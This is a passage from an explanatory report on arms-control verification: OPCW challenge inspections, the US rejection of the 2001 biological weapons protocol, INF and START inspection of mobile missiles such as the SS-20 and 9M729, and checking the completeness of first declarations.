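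### Why has nobody requested a challenge inspection?

No government requested a challenge inspection in the 28 years from the treaty's entry into force to July 2025, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). Governments instead asked for specially arranged missions, which went to Syria, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine, Germany and Britain. The managed-access rules for challenge inspections have therefore never been tested in a real one.

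The closest thing to a challenge inspection came after the 2020 attack on Navalny. Russia invited OPCW experts to investigate, but the visit never took place. TRT World's *Pressure mounts on Syria, Russia to come clean on chemical weapons* reported that Fernando Arias, then the OPCW's Director-General, said Russia had set stricter conditions than other countries. In October 2021, 45 states put formal questions to Russia. The Carnegie Endowment (2021) describes the result as an exchange of accusations.

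The five governments again chose to ask questions in 2026, requesting on 5 March that the Executive Council obtain an explanation of Navalny's death. Russia replied eight days later. France sent a further letter on 4 May, which appears in the OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026).

One likely reason accusers avoid challenge inspections is that the request has to name a site, and they may not know which one. The evidence in the poisoning cases came from the victims. Blum also doubted that an inspection would achieve much in the epibatidine case, because he thought an ordinary laboratory had probably made the toxin and would have time to remove the traces. The Office of Technology Assessment was confident that residues would last, but this doesn't refute him because it was assessing the production of mustard gas and nerve agents.

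A failed inspection could also help the accused government, which would present it as proof of innocence. The panel expected a guilty government to refuse entry or restrict access. It pointed out that refusal is a violation and that the inspectors' report could record how far the host had cooperated. Evidence of obstruction would strengthen the case against the government, but other countries would still have to act on it. The strongest penalties would need approval from the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto. The European Union imposed sanctions on Russian officials over the 2020 poisoning without waiting for an inspection.

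Missing practical information would slow an inspection. In 2025, 51 of the treaty's 193 members had not told the OPCW where inspectors could enter their territory, and 107 had provided no information about which radio frequencies inspectors could use. The OPCW says it is ready to respond to a request, so these gaps don't explain why no member has made one.

The lack of inspection requests weakens the deterrent the panel was counting on. A cheater now has reason to think other governments will hesitate to request an inspection even when they strongly suspect a violation. The lack of requests doesn't show how many countries have cheated, because there would also have been none if every country had complied.

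Routine inspections are also under strain. Britain wants the OPCW to restore its industry inspections to 241 a year. The OPCW normally limits inspectors to seven years of service, which makes it harder to keep experienced staff. It has begun to rehire some former inspectors.

A shortage of money has become the more urgent problem. *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Homeland Security News Wire, October 2026) reported that the OPCW was running out of funds because members, particularly the United States, had not paid their dues on time. In November the Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, said that about 20 million euros, a quarter of the year's budget, was still unpaid. She had asked every division to pause operational activities from 1 December, according to TASS's *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1* (2026). The panel had reached its favourable verdicts on declared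 weapons plants and destruction sites on the assumption that the inspectorate would have enough resources to do its job.

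## Why did the United States reject the biological weapons protocol in 2001?

The United States rejected the protocol because it judged that inspectors would not catch a government making biological weapons in secret, but might expose American biodefence work and companies' trade secrets. The protocol would have added declarations, visits and investigations to the Biological Weapons Convention. The judgement about catching cheaters was sound for routine visits but weaker for the protocol as a whole, because the United States compared the draft with reliable verification rather than with the existing convention.

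### What the draft required

In the early 1990s, government experts listed possible ways to check compliance with the convention. In 1994 its members set up the Ad Hoc Group to turn such measures into a binding agreement, and talks began in 1995. The draft grew to 343 pages, with many brackets around disputed wording. In spring 2001 the chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Toth, replaced it with a 218-page compromise.

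Each year under Toth's text, countries would declare their biodefence work, high-security laboratories, work with listed germs and toxins, and certain production plants. A new inspectorate would visit some of these sites at random. According to Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001), in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, a country would receive at most seven of these visits a year, each by a team of no more than four people for no more than two days. The three were British academics who supported the protocol, and their main reply to Washington was a comparison, simplified here, of the protocol with the convention alone.

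| Task | Draft protocol | Convention alone |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting relevant sites | Compulsory yearly declarations | Information exchanges that many countries skip or fill in patchily |
| Checking the reports | Random visits, and further visits to clear up doubts | Nothing |
| Looking into a suspicious site | Investigation on the spot | Consultations, or a complaint to the UN Security Council |
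| Looking into a suspected attack | Investigation on the spot | Possible UN investigation, if the country concerned invites it |

When the group met in July 2001, delegates speaking for more than 50 of the roughly 55 countries in the talks backed Toth's text as the basis for a final agreement.

### The American case

Donald Mahley, the chief American negotiator, announced the rejection in Geneva on 25 July. In his speech, published as *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), he said that the United States could not support the text "even with changes". According to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, many delegates were shocked that Washington had also turned against the idea of any binding protocol.

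Mahley argued that the measures would not catch or deter a cheater. Thousands of American sites, perhaps tens of thousands, could do work relevant to biological weapons, and the sites change often. The draft covered only a few of them, and inspectors would visit only a few of those. Most visits would also go to the countries least likely to cheat. Mahley said that American officials had considered the most intrusive inspections physically possible and concluded that even those would not give useful, accurate or complete information.

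He also argued that the protocol would endanger biodefence. The United States had the largest biodefence programme that any country in the talks had described, so it had the most to lose from disclosure. Exempting some biodefence sites would give cheaters a loophole, but covering every site would pose a "truly unbearable" risk to secret defensive work.

His third argument concerned trade secrets. A drug plant's total capacity can reveal the size of its market, and the layout of its equipment can reveal why it is efficient. A company could use the draft's safeguards to withhold this information, but a competitor or hostile government might then accuse it of hiding weapons work.

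Mahley's other complaints included some countries' demands to end separate export controls. Pearson and colleagues answered that those demands came from speeches by other delegations. Toth's text required countries to regulate transfers of germs and equipment.

### Would it have caught a cheater?

Edward Lacey, a State Department verification official, had described the evasion scenario two weeks earlier, at a hearing published as the House Committee on Government Reform's *Biological Weapons Convention Protocols* (2002). In his account, a cheating state joins the protocol, then either does weapons work at an undeclared site or hides it inside a declared site with a genuine civilian purpose. If inspectors come, the state cleans up before they arrive, explains away what they find, and as a last resort uses managed access to keep them out of a room.

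Lacey thought this would be easy because a biological programme can be small. He said a militarily useful chemical arsenal requires many tons of poison, while a comparable biological one is measured in pounds. The equipment fits inside an ordinary building. Breweries, yogurt makers and university laboratories have some relevant capability, and nobody could declare them all.

Pearson and colleagues replied that the draft aimed only at the most relevant sites, and that most European countries had only tens of these. Trial surveys found 30 to 50 in Canada, about 40 in Italy and about 50 in the five Nordic countries together. Both sets of numbers can be right, because Mahley was counting the places where a cheater could hide, while his critics were counting the places that inspectors might visit. A cheater could use the sites that the second count leaves out.

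A rough calculation supports Mahley's doubts about the random visits. Pearson and colleagues assumed 2,500 declared sites worldwide, of which inspectors would visit about 3.6 percent a year. If one in four visits to a guilty site raised a well-founded suspicion, the cheater's risk would be 0.9 percent a year, or about 9 percent over ten years. That is well below the 20 percent needed to deter a government with four times as much to lose from being caught as to gain from cheating. Random visits would pose no risk to a cheater at an undeclared site.

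James Leonard, a former American disarmament ambassador, accepted most of this at the same hearing. He agreed that the protocol could not detect a secret programme with high confidence, and he thought the draft should be more intrusive. But he asked the committee to consider the cheater's position. A cheating government could not rule out that someone would defect with evidence, or even samples. Leonard said many governments also believed that American intelligence sees everything, and he was happy to let them think so. He expected a government that wanted biological weapons to stay out of the protocol.

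The defenders also argued that the protocol would make cheating harder. A cheater working inside a declared site would have to keep its story consistent through yearly declarations, questions and possible visits. Hiding the work elsewhere would also be risky, although the defenders emphasized this less. A secret weapons laboratory would probably work with listed germs, so failing to declare it would itself be a violation. An accuser might then have to show only that the laboratory existed and was undeclared, whereas the convention alone requires showing that the work was meant for weapons.

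None of this refutes Lacey, who claimed only that no protocol would make compliance verifiable and declined to say whether greater openness might have other benefits. Leonard was asking whether the draft was better than nothing, and on that question the defenders had the better argument about cheaters. But they had little evidence of how much better the draft would be. Pearson and colleagues used their own judgement to rate the deterrent effect of each measure from "low" to "high".

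The American position had also shifted. In 1994, according to the conference record that Pearson and colleagues quote, Mahley had said that declarations and visits would provide "a solid foundation for the verification regime". In 1998 the United States joined 28 other countries in calling for declarations, visits and investigations. During the talks it also persuaded the other countries to require declarations of fewer biodefence and production sites, then complained that the declarations would be incomplete. The American role in narrowing the declarations weakens that complaint, but not Mahley's further claim that even the strictest inspections would fail.

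Amy Smithson of the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, also criticised the draft in 2001, but she wanted a technically stronger protocol.

### What the Soviet Union did

The Soviet Union, one of the three governments that look after the convention as its depositaries, ran the largest known violation of it. From the 1970s, much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise. This was Lacey's scenario of weapons work under a legitimate cover, but on a far larger scale than he thought necessary. The whole Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people.

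The Soviet programme was large, but Lacey told the committee that the United States had established the violation only after years of gathering intelligence. The decisive help came in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described the programme from the inside.

British and American experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991. They saw laboratories and equipment that seemed far too large for the stated civilian purposes, while their hosts kept some areas closed and denied that the programme was offensive. The visitors left more convinced that it was, but without proof that could settle the matter publicly. In 1992 the new Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the programme had existed.

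That September, Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit one another's non-military biological sites. Russian teams went to American and British sites in return, including some owned by the drug company Pfizer. The three countries never agreed on access to military sites, and when the visits stopped in the mid-1990s, Russia's military laboratories were still closed to outsiders.

This history supports Lacey's view that human sources are important, since the visitors knew where to go and what to ask largely because of Pasechnik. It counts against Lacey's claim that a violator could easily clean up. A large programme leaves buildings and equipment that are hard to explain even after staff remove the germs, though a small one might not.

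It also complicates Leonard's prediction that cheaters would stay out, because the Soviet Union joined the convention and cheated. But joining carried little risk, since the convention gave nobody the right to inspect. A protocol with investigations would have made membership riskier for a cheater, and other governments would have learned something from a refusal to join.

### Could visitors be kept from the secrets?

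Mahley's fears about secrets are harder to test, because he gave no example of a biodefence project that the draft would have exposed. Pearson and colleagues pointed out that the draft did not require countries to declare their vulnerabilities, and that other countries with biodefence programmes had accepted it. The United States may still have had more to protect than those countries did.

There was more evidence about companies. Pearson and colleagues list 11 reports of practice visits between 1996 and 2000, in countries as different as Iran, Germany and Australia. Most of the visits were to vaccine plants and other industrial sites, and two were to biodefence sites. They concluded that the risk to secrets was minimal. They also quote Mahley's own testimony from September 2000 that inspections under the chemical treaty had not sacrificed sensitive American information, and that he was confident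 of achieving the same protection for biology.

But governments that wanted the protocol ran most of these trials, and none took place at an American drug company. Mahley told the House committee that Washington had consulted the industry regularly but had held no official practice visits at its sites. The results would have been useful only if shared with other companies, and no firm wanted its competitors to learn about its plant. The industry's trade association opposed routine visits and preferred investigations of specific accusations. The trials therefore provided little evidence about whether visits would harm the companies that objected most strongly.

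Mahley's arguments also seem to conflict. If a government can easily hide a weapons programme from four visitors in two days, a drug company should be able to hide its production methods, especially since the host of a random visit could decide what access to give. Mahley's best answer is that a cheater can remove the germs before the visitors come, but a company can't rearrange its factory, and an expert may learn something useful just by walking through it.

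### The trade-off between transparency and security

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this problem has blocked agreements on many kinds of weapon. An agreement has to reveal enough to show that a country is complying, without revealing so much that its rival gains a military advantage. In their model, one country might arm in secret and another watches it. If the first admits no inspectors, an agreement can hold only when:

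δ × [λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ δ × λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort produces weapons in a given period, and τ is the chance that the watching country notices an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is what the two countries together save by avoiding an arms race or war, G is the cheater's gain from having the weapons, and k is the cost of the effort. The factor δ, slightly below 1, reduces the value of later benefits. The left side is the most the cheater can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

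If S is 20, G is 80, k is 2 and λ is 10 percent, and we ignore δ, the right side is 6 and the agreement holds when τ is at least 22 percent. The model assumes that everyone learns immediately when the effort succeeds, which is doubtful for biological weapons. If success stays as secret as failure, τ must be at least 30 percent.

Letting inspectors in raises τ. But what they learn may also help the watching country attack or build up its own forces more effectively, and that country may then do better by breaking the agreement. If the openness needed to deter one side from cheating gives the other too large an advantage, no agreement will work. One of Coe and Vaynman's examples is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, which they say obstructed inspectors because it feared the United States would use the inspectors' findings to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. That can't be the whole explanation, because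 Iraq was hiding a biological weapons programme in the early 1990s.

The trade-off fits Mahley's worry about biodefence well, because an enemy can learn from a country's defensive research where its defences are weak. It fits trade secrets less closely, because losing them mainly costs money.

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) ask why the trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. They classified 24 weapons technologies by two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a military use from a civilian one. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology, and so how many unrelated secrets an inspector might come across.

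| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Best prospects for agreement: long-range missiles since 1970 | Limits are possible without close inspection: warships |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Close inspection is necessary but tolerable: nuclear material | "Dead zone": drones, cyber weapons, biotechnology since 1953 |

In the dead zone, inspectors have to look so closely to learn anything that they see too much. Vaynman and Volpe found that governments had failed to reach agreements on almost every technology there. The Biological Weapons Convention is the exception, and they count it as support for their theory because its verification problems made it a flawed agreement. That is reasonable if the theory is about verification, but the convention also shows that governments will sometimes ban a weapon they can't check for.

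The theory has more trouble explaining why chemical weapons got an inspectorate and biological weapons did not. Vaynman and Volpe say that both are weapons for specialised units and that both have civilian counterparts throughout the economy, yet they place only biotechnology in the dead zone. Mahley argued that relatively few plants make the ingredients of chemical weapons, and that those plants need recognisable equipment because the materials are toxic and corrosive. Pearson and colleagues objected that Iraq had not made its chemical weapons the way Western armies did, and that the chemical treaty also leaves many capable plants undeclared. The difference in scale, which Lacey described as tons against pounds, is probably more important, because a smaller programme leaves inspectors less to find.

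Daley notes that the talks also broke down over political disputes about commercial confidentiality, biodefence and export controls, and argues that the nature of the technology made those disputes harder to settle.

### Since 2001

Whitehair and Brugger reported for the Arms Control Association, in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*, that the talks collapsed that summer. Mahley had promised other ideas for strengthening the convention. Pearson and colleagues predicted that the rejection would "poison the water" for any American proposal and that nothing would replace the protocol in the foreseeable future. The second prediction has held up. According to Daley, the convention still had no standing international verification system as of August 2026.

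In December 2022, the members of the Biological Weapons Convention set up a working group to consider ways of strengthening the convention, including verification. In September 2025, President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention. He said the United States would also develop an AI verification system for it, but he did not explain how the system would work.

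Software might help inspectors compare declarations with trade records, scientific papers and satellite images, and notice sites that a country had left out. It would help less with judging intent, which Lacey considered the main difficulty, because the same equipment and germs can serve a vaccine programme or a weapons programme. It could also worsen the trade-off between finding violations and protecting secrets. Daley warns that the analysis used to find violations can also extract secrets from harmless-looking compliance data, and that a government has to consider what might be extracted with future software from data it hands over today.

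Political timing may matter as much as the tools. Vaynman's 2026 book, summarised in New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*, argues that uncertainty caused by a change of leader or domestic unrest can make arms control between adversaries possible. The visits to Russian biological sites fit that pattern, since the three governments agreed to them less than a year after the Soviet Union broke up.

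## How did fear of hidden mobile missiles shape the INF and START treaties?

Fear of hidden mobile missiles led American negotiators to seek checks at almost every stage of a missile's life, from the factory gate to its destruction. Analysts could reliably count silos in satellite images, but not missiles in storage. The INF Treaty banned a whole class of missiles, so finding even one after the deadline would prove a violation. START allowed some mobile missiles, so inspectors had to tell the permitted ones from any extras. Under both treaties, a missile built and stored at secret sites could still have escaped inspection.

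### Why mobile missiles are hard to count

A missile silo takes a long time to build and cannot move. As the Heritage Foundation explained in 1987, the American-Soviet agreements of the 1970s therefore counted launchers, which satellites could see. A mobile missile, carried by truck or train, can move between satellite passes, park under a shelter or stay in a warehouse for years.

According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Capability of the United States to Monitor Compliance with the START Treaty* (1992), American intelligence could count silo missiles with "virtual certainty" and deployed mobile missiles adequately, but its ability to monitor mobile missiles in storage was "questionable".

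Even the count of deployed launchers had gaps. The SS-20 was a Soviet mobile missile with three warheads and a range of about 5,000 kilometres, and NATO saw it as the main nuclear threat to Western Europe. In the mid-1980s the Joint Chiefs of Staff put the number of SS-20 launchers at 441, including 36 (about 8 percent) that were "currently unlocated", according to a passage Senator Jesse Helms quoted in *Letter to Kenneth Adelman from Jesse Helms*.

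The Americans worried most about a secret reserve. The Soviet Union could show its permitted missiles and keep others in storage, then bring those out in a crisis to enlarge its force or reload launchers that had already fired. Some critics thought it already had such a force. A list of alleged violations in the Congressional Record includes the secret deployment of 100 to 200 SS-16 intercontinental missiles at the Plesetsk test range.

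### What a hidden force would need

A cheater first needs missiles that the other side hasn't counted. It could leave existing missiles out of its declaration or build new ones at an undeclared plant. The missiles then need storage, launchers, trained crews, maintenance and occasional flight tests.

Storage is the easiest of these to hide, because satellites can observe little of a missile kept in a building, and flight tests are the hardest, because radars can track them. Maintenance matters more the longer the missiles stay hidden. Woolf notes that any missiles the Soviet Union hid before START would have been ageing by 2010, probably without proper maintenance.

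A cheater can avoid several of these risks if the treaty permits some missiles of the same type. It can test a permitted missile openly, as in the Livermore example, and train its crews on permitted launchers. A total ban leaves no permitted missiles or launchers to use this way, which is why hiding SS-20s under INF would have been harder than hiding extra intercontinental missiles under START.

### How the INF Treaty tried to close the routes

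The INF Treaty banned possessing, producing or flight-testing the missiles it covered. The United States and the Soviet Union eventually destroyed more than 2,600 missiles.

A cheater might understate how many missiles it had at known bases. The two countries therefore exchanged detailed data on their missiles and their locations, and inspectors made baseline visits to check the figures. Inspectors watched the missiles being destroyed to stop a country from faking it. They then made close-out visits to confirm that no banned missiles or equipment remained at the old sites.

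An old base would be a convenient place to bring hidden missiles back to, since it already had suitable buildings and roads. The CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* says inspectors could therefore return to former sites at short notice. The Soviet Union might also have mixed SS-20s with similar missiles at bases the treaty didn't cover. Woolf says negotiators tried to deter this by requiring countries to display mobile missiles at those bases for satellites to see.

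These inspections covered only declared sites, so the parties relied on satellites and other intelligence to find secret depots. In March 1990 the Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that East Germany had secretly held 24 SS-23s, another type of missile covered by the ban. The missiles had stayed out of public view for almost two years after the treaty took effect.

### The factory at Votkinsk

Production was the hardest part of the ban to check, because the Soviet Union wanted to keep making the SS-25, an intercontinental missile that INF allowed but that looked much like the SS-20. It assembled the SS-25 in the same plant that had assembled SS-20s, at Votkinsk, a closed city about 1,000 kilometres north-east of Moscow.

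According to the official history *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, the SS-25 and SS-20 had similar first stages, came in canisters of about the same size and weight, and left the plant in similar railcars. The SS-25 had three stages and the SS-20 only two, but nobody could see that from outside a sealed canister. The second stage was 3.07 metres long in the SS-25 and 2.87 metres in the SS-20, so inspectors had to detect a difference of 20 centimetres inside a closed container.

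Twenty-four American inspectors arrived on 2 July 1988. The treaty allowed up to 30 inspectors for up to 13 years. They could watch the gates and patrol the perimeter day and night but could not enter the plant. They could weigh and measure any railcar large and heavy enough to carry an INF missile. Soviet negotiators had proposed letting them use imaging equipment, and the Americans installed a large X-ray machine called CargoScan. Soviet inspectors had similar rights at a former rocket-motor plant in Magna, Utah.

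The Americans could also have eight canisters a year opened for inspection. These openings would have been a weak check by themselves. If the plant shipped 80 canisters a year and one held an SS-20, eight random openings would have only a 10 percent chance of finding it. If ten held SS-20s, the chance of finding at least one would be about 67 percent. Imaging every suitable railcar could catch a single missile, and the openings guarded against errors or tricks in the imaging.

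The arrangement nearly broke down in March 1990, when Soviet officials refused to let the Americans X-ray three missile containers. Secretary of State James Baker protested to his Soviet counterpart. According to *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* in The Moscow Times, the two sides disagreed about whether CargoScan, the X-ray machine, was ready for use. They agreed on changes, and it was working by the end of the month. The refusal showed how much the inspectors depended on Soviet cooperation, though it wasn't evidence that the containers held SS-20s.

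### How many SS-20s were there?

While the Senate was considering the INF Treaty in 1988, American intelligence agencies disagreed about how many SS-20s the Soviet Union had made. The Soviet Union had declared 650. The Defense Intelligence Agency believed there were about 1,000, while the CIA's estimates were closer to the Soviet figure, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Arms Pact Defenders Fire Back at Helms*.

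Helms, who led the opposition to the treaty, called the Soviet count "absurdly low". He argued that if American intelligence was right, the Soviet Union was already violating the treaty, and he asked President Reagan to have the debate suspended until the agencies agreed.

But the higher estimate might have been wrong. Satellites could not watch missile factories all the time, and Woolf says analysts had trouble telling which vehicles leaving the factories carried missiles. Most of the disputed SS-20s would also have been spares. The United States counted 441 launchers, so the Soviet figure meant about 1.5 missiles per launcher and the Defense Intelligence Agency's figure meant more than two.

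Helms had some reason to distrust the lower estimates. *Principal Findings by the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence*, written about an earlier treaty, acknowledged that American monitoring had sometimes underestimated how fast the Soviet Union was deploying weapons. The public record doesn't settle the SS-20 dispute. The released pages of the CIA's *SS-20 Production Estimate* (1988), a file prepared for a Senate hearing that February, contain no production figures, and the CIA has withheld several other pages.

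William Webster, the CIA's director, confirmed that Helms's material was substantively accurate. But according to The Press' *Ratifications of I.N.F. pact begin* (1988), he wrote that the data alone were not enough to judge whether the United States could monitor the treaty. The administration argued that a hidden force would not be militarily significant. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, called the treaty "militarily sufficient and adequately verifiable", according to Time's *INF Faces a Final Hurdle*. Paul Nitze told senators he had "high confidence, not perfect confidence" that the Soviet Union could not deploy a militarily meaningful force for long without giving some sign of it.

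An argument against the treaty also made hidden SS-20s seem less important. General Bernard Rogers, a former NATO commander, complained in an article in the CIA file that the Soviet Union would give up only about 3 percent of its nuclear warheads. Almost all the rest could still strike Western Europe. 350 SS-20s missing from the declaration could have carried 1,050 warheads, about 2 percent of the arsenal by Rogers's figures. Hiding them would have been a serious violation, but it would have given the Soviet Union few targets it couldn't already hit.

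The treaty's supporters had the stronger case even if the higher estimate was right. Without the treaty, the Soviet Union could have kept all 1,000 missiles openly. The treaty required it to destroy the 650 it had declared, and it could no longer openly test the rest or train crews to use them. The Senate approved the treaty in May 1988 by 93 votes to 5.

### How START handled permitted missiles

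The Soviet Union had two types of mobile intercontinental missile. The SS-25 travelled by road and carried one warhead, and the SS-24 travelled by rail and carried ten. START allowed each side up to 1,100 warheads on such missiles. The table lists the treaty's main rules and the evasion routes they addressed.

| Evasion route | START's answer |
|---|---|
| Build up a large lawful stock of spares, then deploy them suddenly | No more than 250 stored mobile missiles and 110 spare launchers |
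| Scatter missiles where satellites are unlikely to look | Basing only in designated restricted areas or rail garrisons |
| Make more missiles than declared at a known plant | Inspectors at the exits of plants that assemble mobile missiles |
| Slip extra missiles into a declared base | A serial number on every mobile missile, which inspectors compare with an agreed list |
| Move missiles between the declared force and a secret store | Notice at least 24 hours before a deployed missile relocates and within 48 hours of its arrival |
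| Bring extra missiles back from an exercise | Notice of the exercise, and a right to inspect the base afterwards |
| Report missiles as retired but keep them | Destruction by agreed methods |

The serial numbers, which the treaty called unique identifiers, show how much these measures depended on one another. Under the State Department's *Procedures Relating to Unique Identifiers*, the inspected country applied the numbers itself, using its own technology, so a cheater might have put the same number on two missiles. Inspectors at one base would not have noticed unless they also found the second missile. But inspectors at the factory gate could count new missiles as they left, which made it much harder to get a duplicate out of a declared plant unnoticed.

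The biggest remaining gap was undeclared production. American negotiators had wanted inspectors at the plants that made solid rocket motors, to account for the motors before missiles were assembled. The Soviet Union resisted, and the Americans gave way in return for concessions on the American B-1 and B-2 bombers. The chief American negotiator acknowledged that the final treaty gave less confidence that nobody was making or storing extra missiles at undeclared sites. Either side could ask to visit a suspicious site, but the host could refuse.

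In 1992 the Director of Central Intelligence said that the United States could "neither confirm nor refute" the Soviet figures for stored missiles, but he judged that the Soviet Union had not maintained a large-scale programme to hide several hundred or more long-range missiles. This did not rule out a smaller hidden force, whose importance would depend on the type of missile. Two hundred hidden SS-25s would carry 200 warheads, about 3 percent of the 6,000 that START allowed each side, while 200 SS-24s would carry 2,000, a third of the limit.

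The Joint Chiefs considered the intelligence agencies' cheating scenarios militarily unimportant, but declined to say how many hidden missiles would matter. The Senate Intelligence Committee wanted the Chiefs to specify what types and levels of cheating would be significant, preferably before the agencies published their scenarios. This was sensible, because without such a threshold senators couldn't tell whether the agencies' uncertainty was acceptable.

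The committee accepted the treaty largely because the Soviet Union had collapsed. It wrote that the treaty's weaknesses would have caused "much more concern" if the Soviet Union had remained united and aggressive. It still worried about secret military programmes, and cited Russia's biological weapons work as a sign that the military might be able to violate START too.

By 2010 those worries had eased further. According to Woolf, Russia was adding only six or seven mobile missiles a year, compared with dozens in the 1980s, and the United States had 15 years of inspection records. New START therefore dropped the limits on stored mobile missiles and the inspections after exercises. It also did not resume the monitoring at Votkinsk, which had continued under START until December 2009. But it extended serial numbers to all the missiles and heavy bombers it covered.

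The Heritage Foundation's *New START* objected that these changes made a covert mobile force harder to detect. The criticism was fair, since nobody would now independently count new missiles as they left the plant. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* pointed out that inspectors had 35 Russian sites to cover, compared with around 70 before, so they could visit a larger share each year. This improved the monitoring of declared sites but didn't help inspectors find secret ones.

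### The 9M729

The best-known accusation of cheating on the INF Treaty concerns Russia's 9M729, a ground-launched cruise missile. American officials say that the missile has a banned range and that Russia disguised it as a permitted one by developing it through tests that looked lawful.

According to the US statement *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation* (2018), a country could lawfully test a missile beyond the treaty's 500-kilometre limit from a fixed launcher on land if it intended to base the missile elsewhere, such as on a ship. Coats said that Russia first flew the 9M729 well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then flew the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher.

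Each test alone could pass as lawful. The long flight might have tested a naval missile, and the short one a ground missile with a permitted range. Together, the tests allowed Russia to develop a mobile missile with a banned range. The American case therefore depended on knowing that both tests used the same missile, and Coats did not say publicly how intelligence agencies knew they did. The Diplomat's *US Intelligence Chief Clarifies the Nature of Russia's INF Treaty Violation* (2018) suggested that this method of testing might partly explain why the Obama administration had not published conclusive evidence.

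Russia denied any violation. The United States publicly named the missile in November 2017, according to CSIS's *US Official Identifies Missile Believed to Violate INF Treaty*. A year later, Russian Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov acknowledged that the 9M729 existed and that Russia had tested it, but said it complied with the treaty. The Drive's *Russia Admits Its Allegedly Treaty-Busting Cruise Missile Exists, But Denies U.S. Claims* (2018) reported that Russia also accused Washington of inventing the charge to learn about Russian missiles. Coats said Russia still refused to answer questions about the long flights from the fixed launcher.

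A technical analysis published by The Insider found that the missile's range is probably well over 500 kilometres. This supports the American charge without relying on the secret intelligence, but the analysis only estimates the missile's capability and does not show how Russia tested it.

INF inspections had ended in 2001, when the 13-year inspection period ran out, although the ban itself had no end date. Coats thought Russia probably began developing the 9M729 by the mid-2000s. Continued inspections probably would not have caught it, because the equipment at Votkinsk was designed to detect the stages of a ballistic missile, and the 9M729 was a cruise missile from another design bureau. American inspectors were still at Votkinsk under START when Russia began testing the missile in the late 2000s. To catch it, inspectors would have needed access to the test site, or a right to examine new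 cruise missiles and their launchers.

The United States detected the activity, but that didn't stop it. American officials raised the matter with Russia from 2013, and by late 2018 Russia had deployed several battalions of the missiles, according to Coats. The United States withdrew from the treaty the following year. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium* reported that Russia later said it would no longer observe its own moratorium on such missiles, complaining about land-based American launchers that can fire Tomahawk cruise missiles.

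### After New START

New START inspections stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed. Russia closed its sites to inspection in August 2022, citing obstacles to its own inspections in the United States, according to TASS's *New Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty* (2026). Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

No binding limits or inspection rights replaced New START. TRT World's *Nuclear treaty that kept world peace just expired* (2026) reported that Russia would keep to the old limits only as long as the United States did. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned a reported handshake deal to avoid drastic steps for six months while the two sides talked. After those six months, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that the two sides were not talking and that Moscow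 saw no point in making new proposals.

Each country still has satellites, other intelligence sources and years of inspection records, but the records become less useful as new missiles replace old ones. Both START treaties also forbade concealing missiles from the other side's satellites, with exceptions for bases and protective shelters. That restriction has lapsed too, so either country may now hide mobile missiles without breaking any agreement between them.

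## How can inspectors tell whether a first declaration is complete?

Inspectors can rarely prove that a first declaration is complete. They can compare it with production records, physical traces and the accounts of people who did the work, then judge whether anything important could be missing. Their success depends mostly on how fully the government that made the declaration cooperates. South Africa opened its files and sites in the early 1990s, and the IAEA concluded that the country's uranium declaration was consistent with what its plants could have produced. North Korea refused access to two sites, and a decade later the IAEA still could not verify the country's plutonium declaration.

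### Correctness and completeness

A declaration is correct if everything it lists is there, and complete if it leaves nothing out. Suppose a country declares 100 missiles and inspectors find all 100 at the listed bases. If the country has another 20 missiles in an unlisted warehouse, its declaration is correct but incomplete.

The IAEA learned from Iraq why a declaration must be complete as well as correct. A large secret Iraqi nuclear weapons programme came to light after the 1991 Gulf War, and part of it had been close to research sites that the IAEA was inspecting, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995). In PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a set of interviews from an American national laboratory, former IAEA officials recall debating whether a correct declaration was necessarily complete.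 They decided that it wasn't, and that the agency had to check for both correctness and completeness.

The best time to hide something is often before monitoring begins, as Melman's Team B argued in 1958. Nobody outside the country has a reliable count yet, so a cheater only has to leave existing items off a list, whereas a missile built later has to get past the monitors at the factory gate. The cheater also has time to move the items and decide which records to keep. If the omission succeeds, every later inspection starts from a false total. The American dispute over how many SS-20s the Soviet Union had made was about an omission of this kind.

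### Records and material balances

Inspectors usually begin with operating records. For a reactor that makes plutonium, these include the fuel loaded, the power produced and the temperature of the coolant. Inspectors can compare them with other files, such as uranium purchases and electricity bills, so a forger has to make all of these agree. Fetter (1993), in *Nuclear Archaeology*, thought that people who knew a plant very well could still forge a consistent set. Inspectors can also test the age of paper records, because paper fibres and ink change over the years. Computer files are easier to alter without leaving a trace.

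The records feed into a material balance, which compares what a country made with what it can show:

unaccounted for = produced − in store − used or lost

The result can be hard to interpret. For example, suppose a hypothetical reactor runs at 30 megawatts for 300 days a year over ten years. At Fetter's rate of about one gram of plutonium per megawatt-day, it would make about 90 kilograms.

| Item | Plutonium (kg) | Possible error (kg) |
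|---|---|---|
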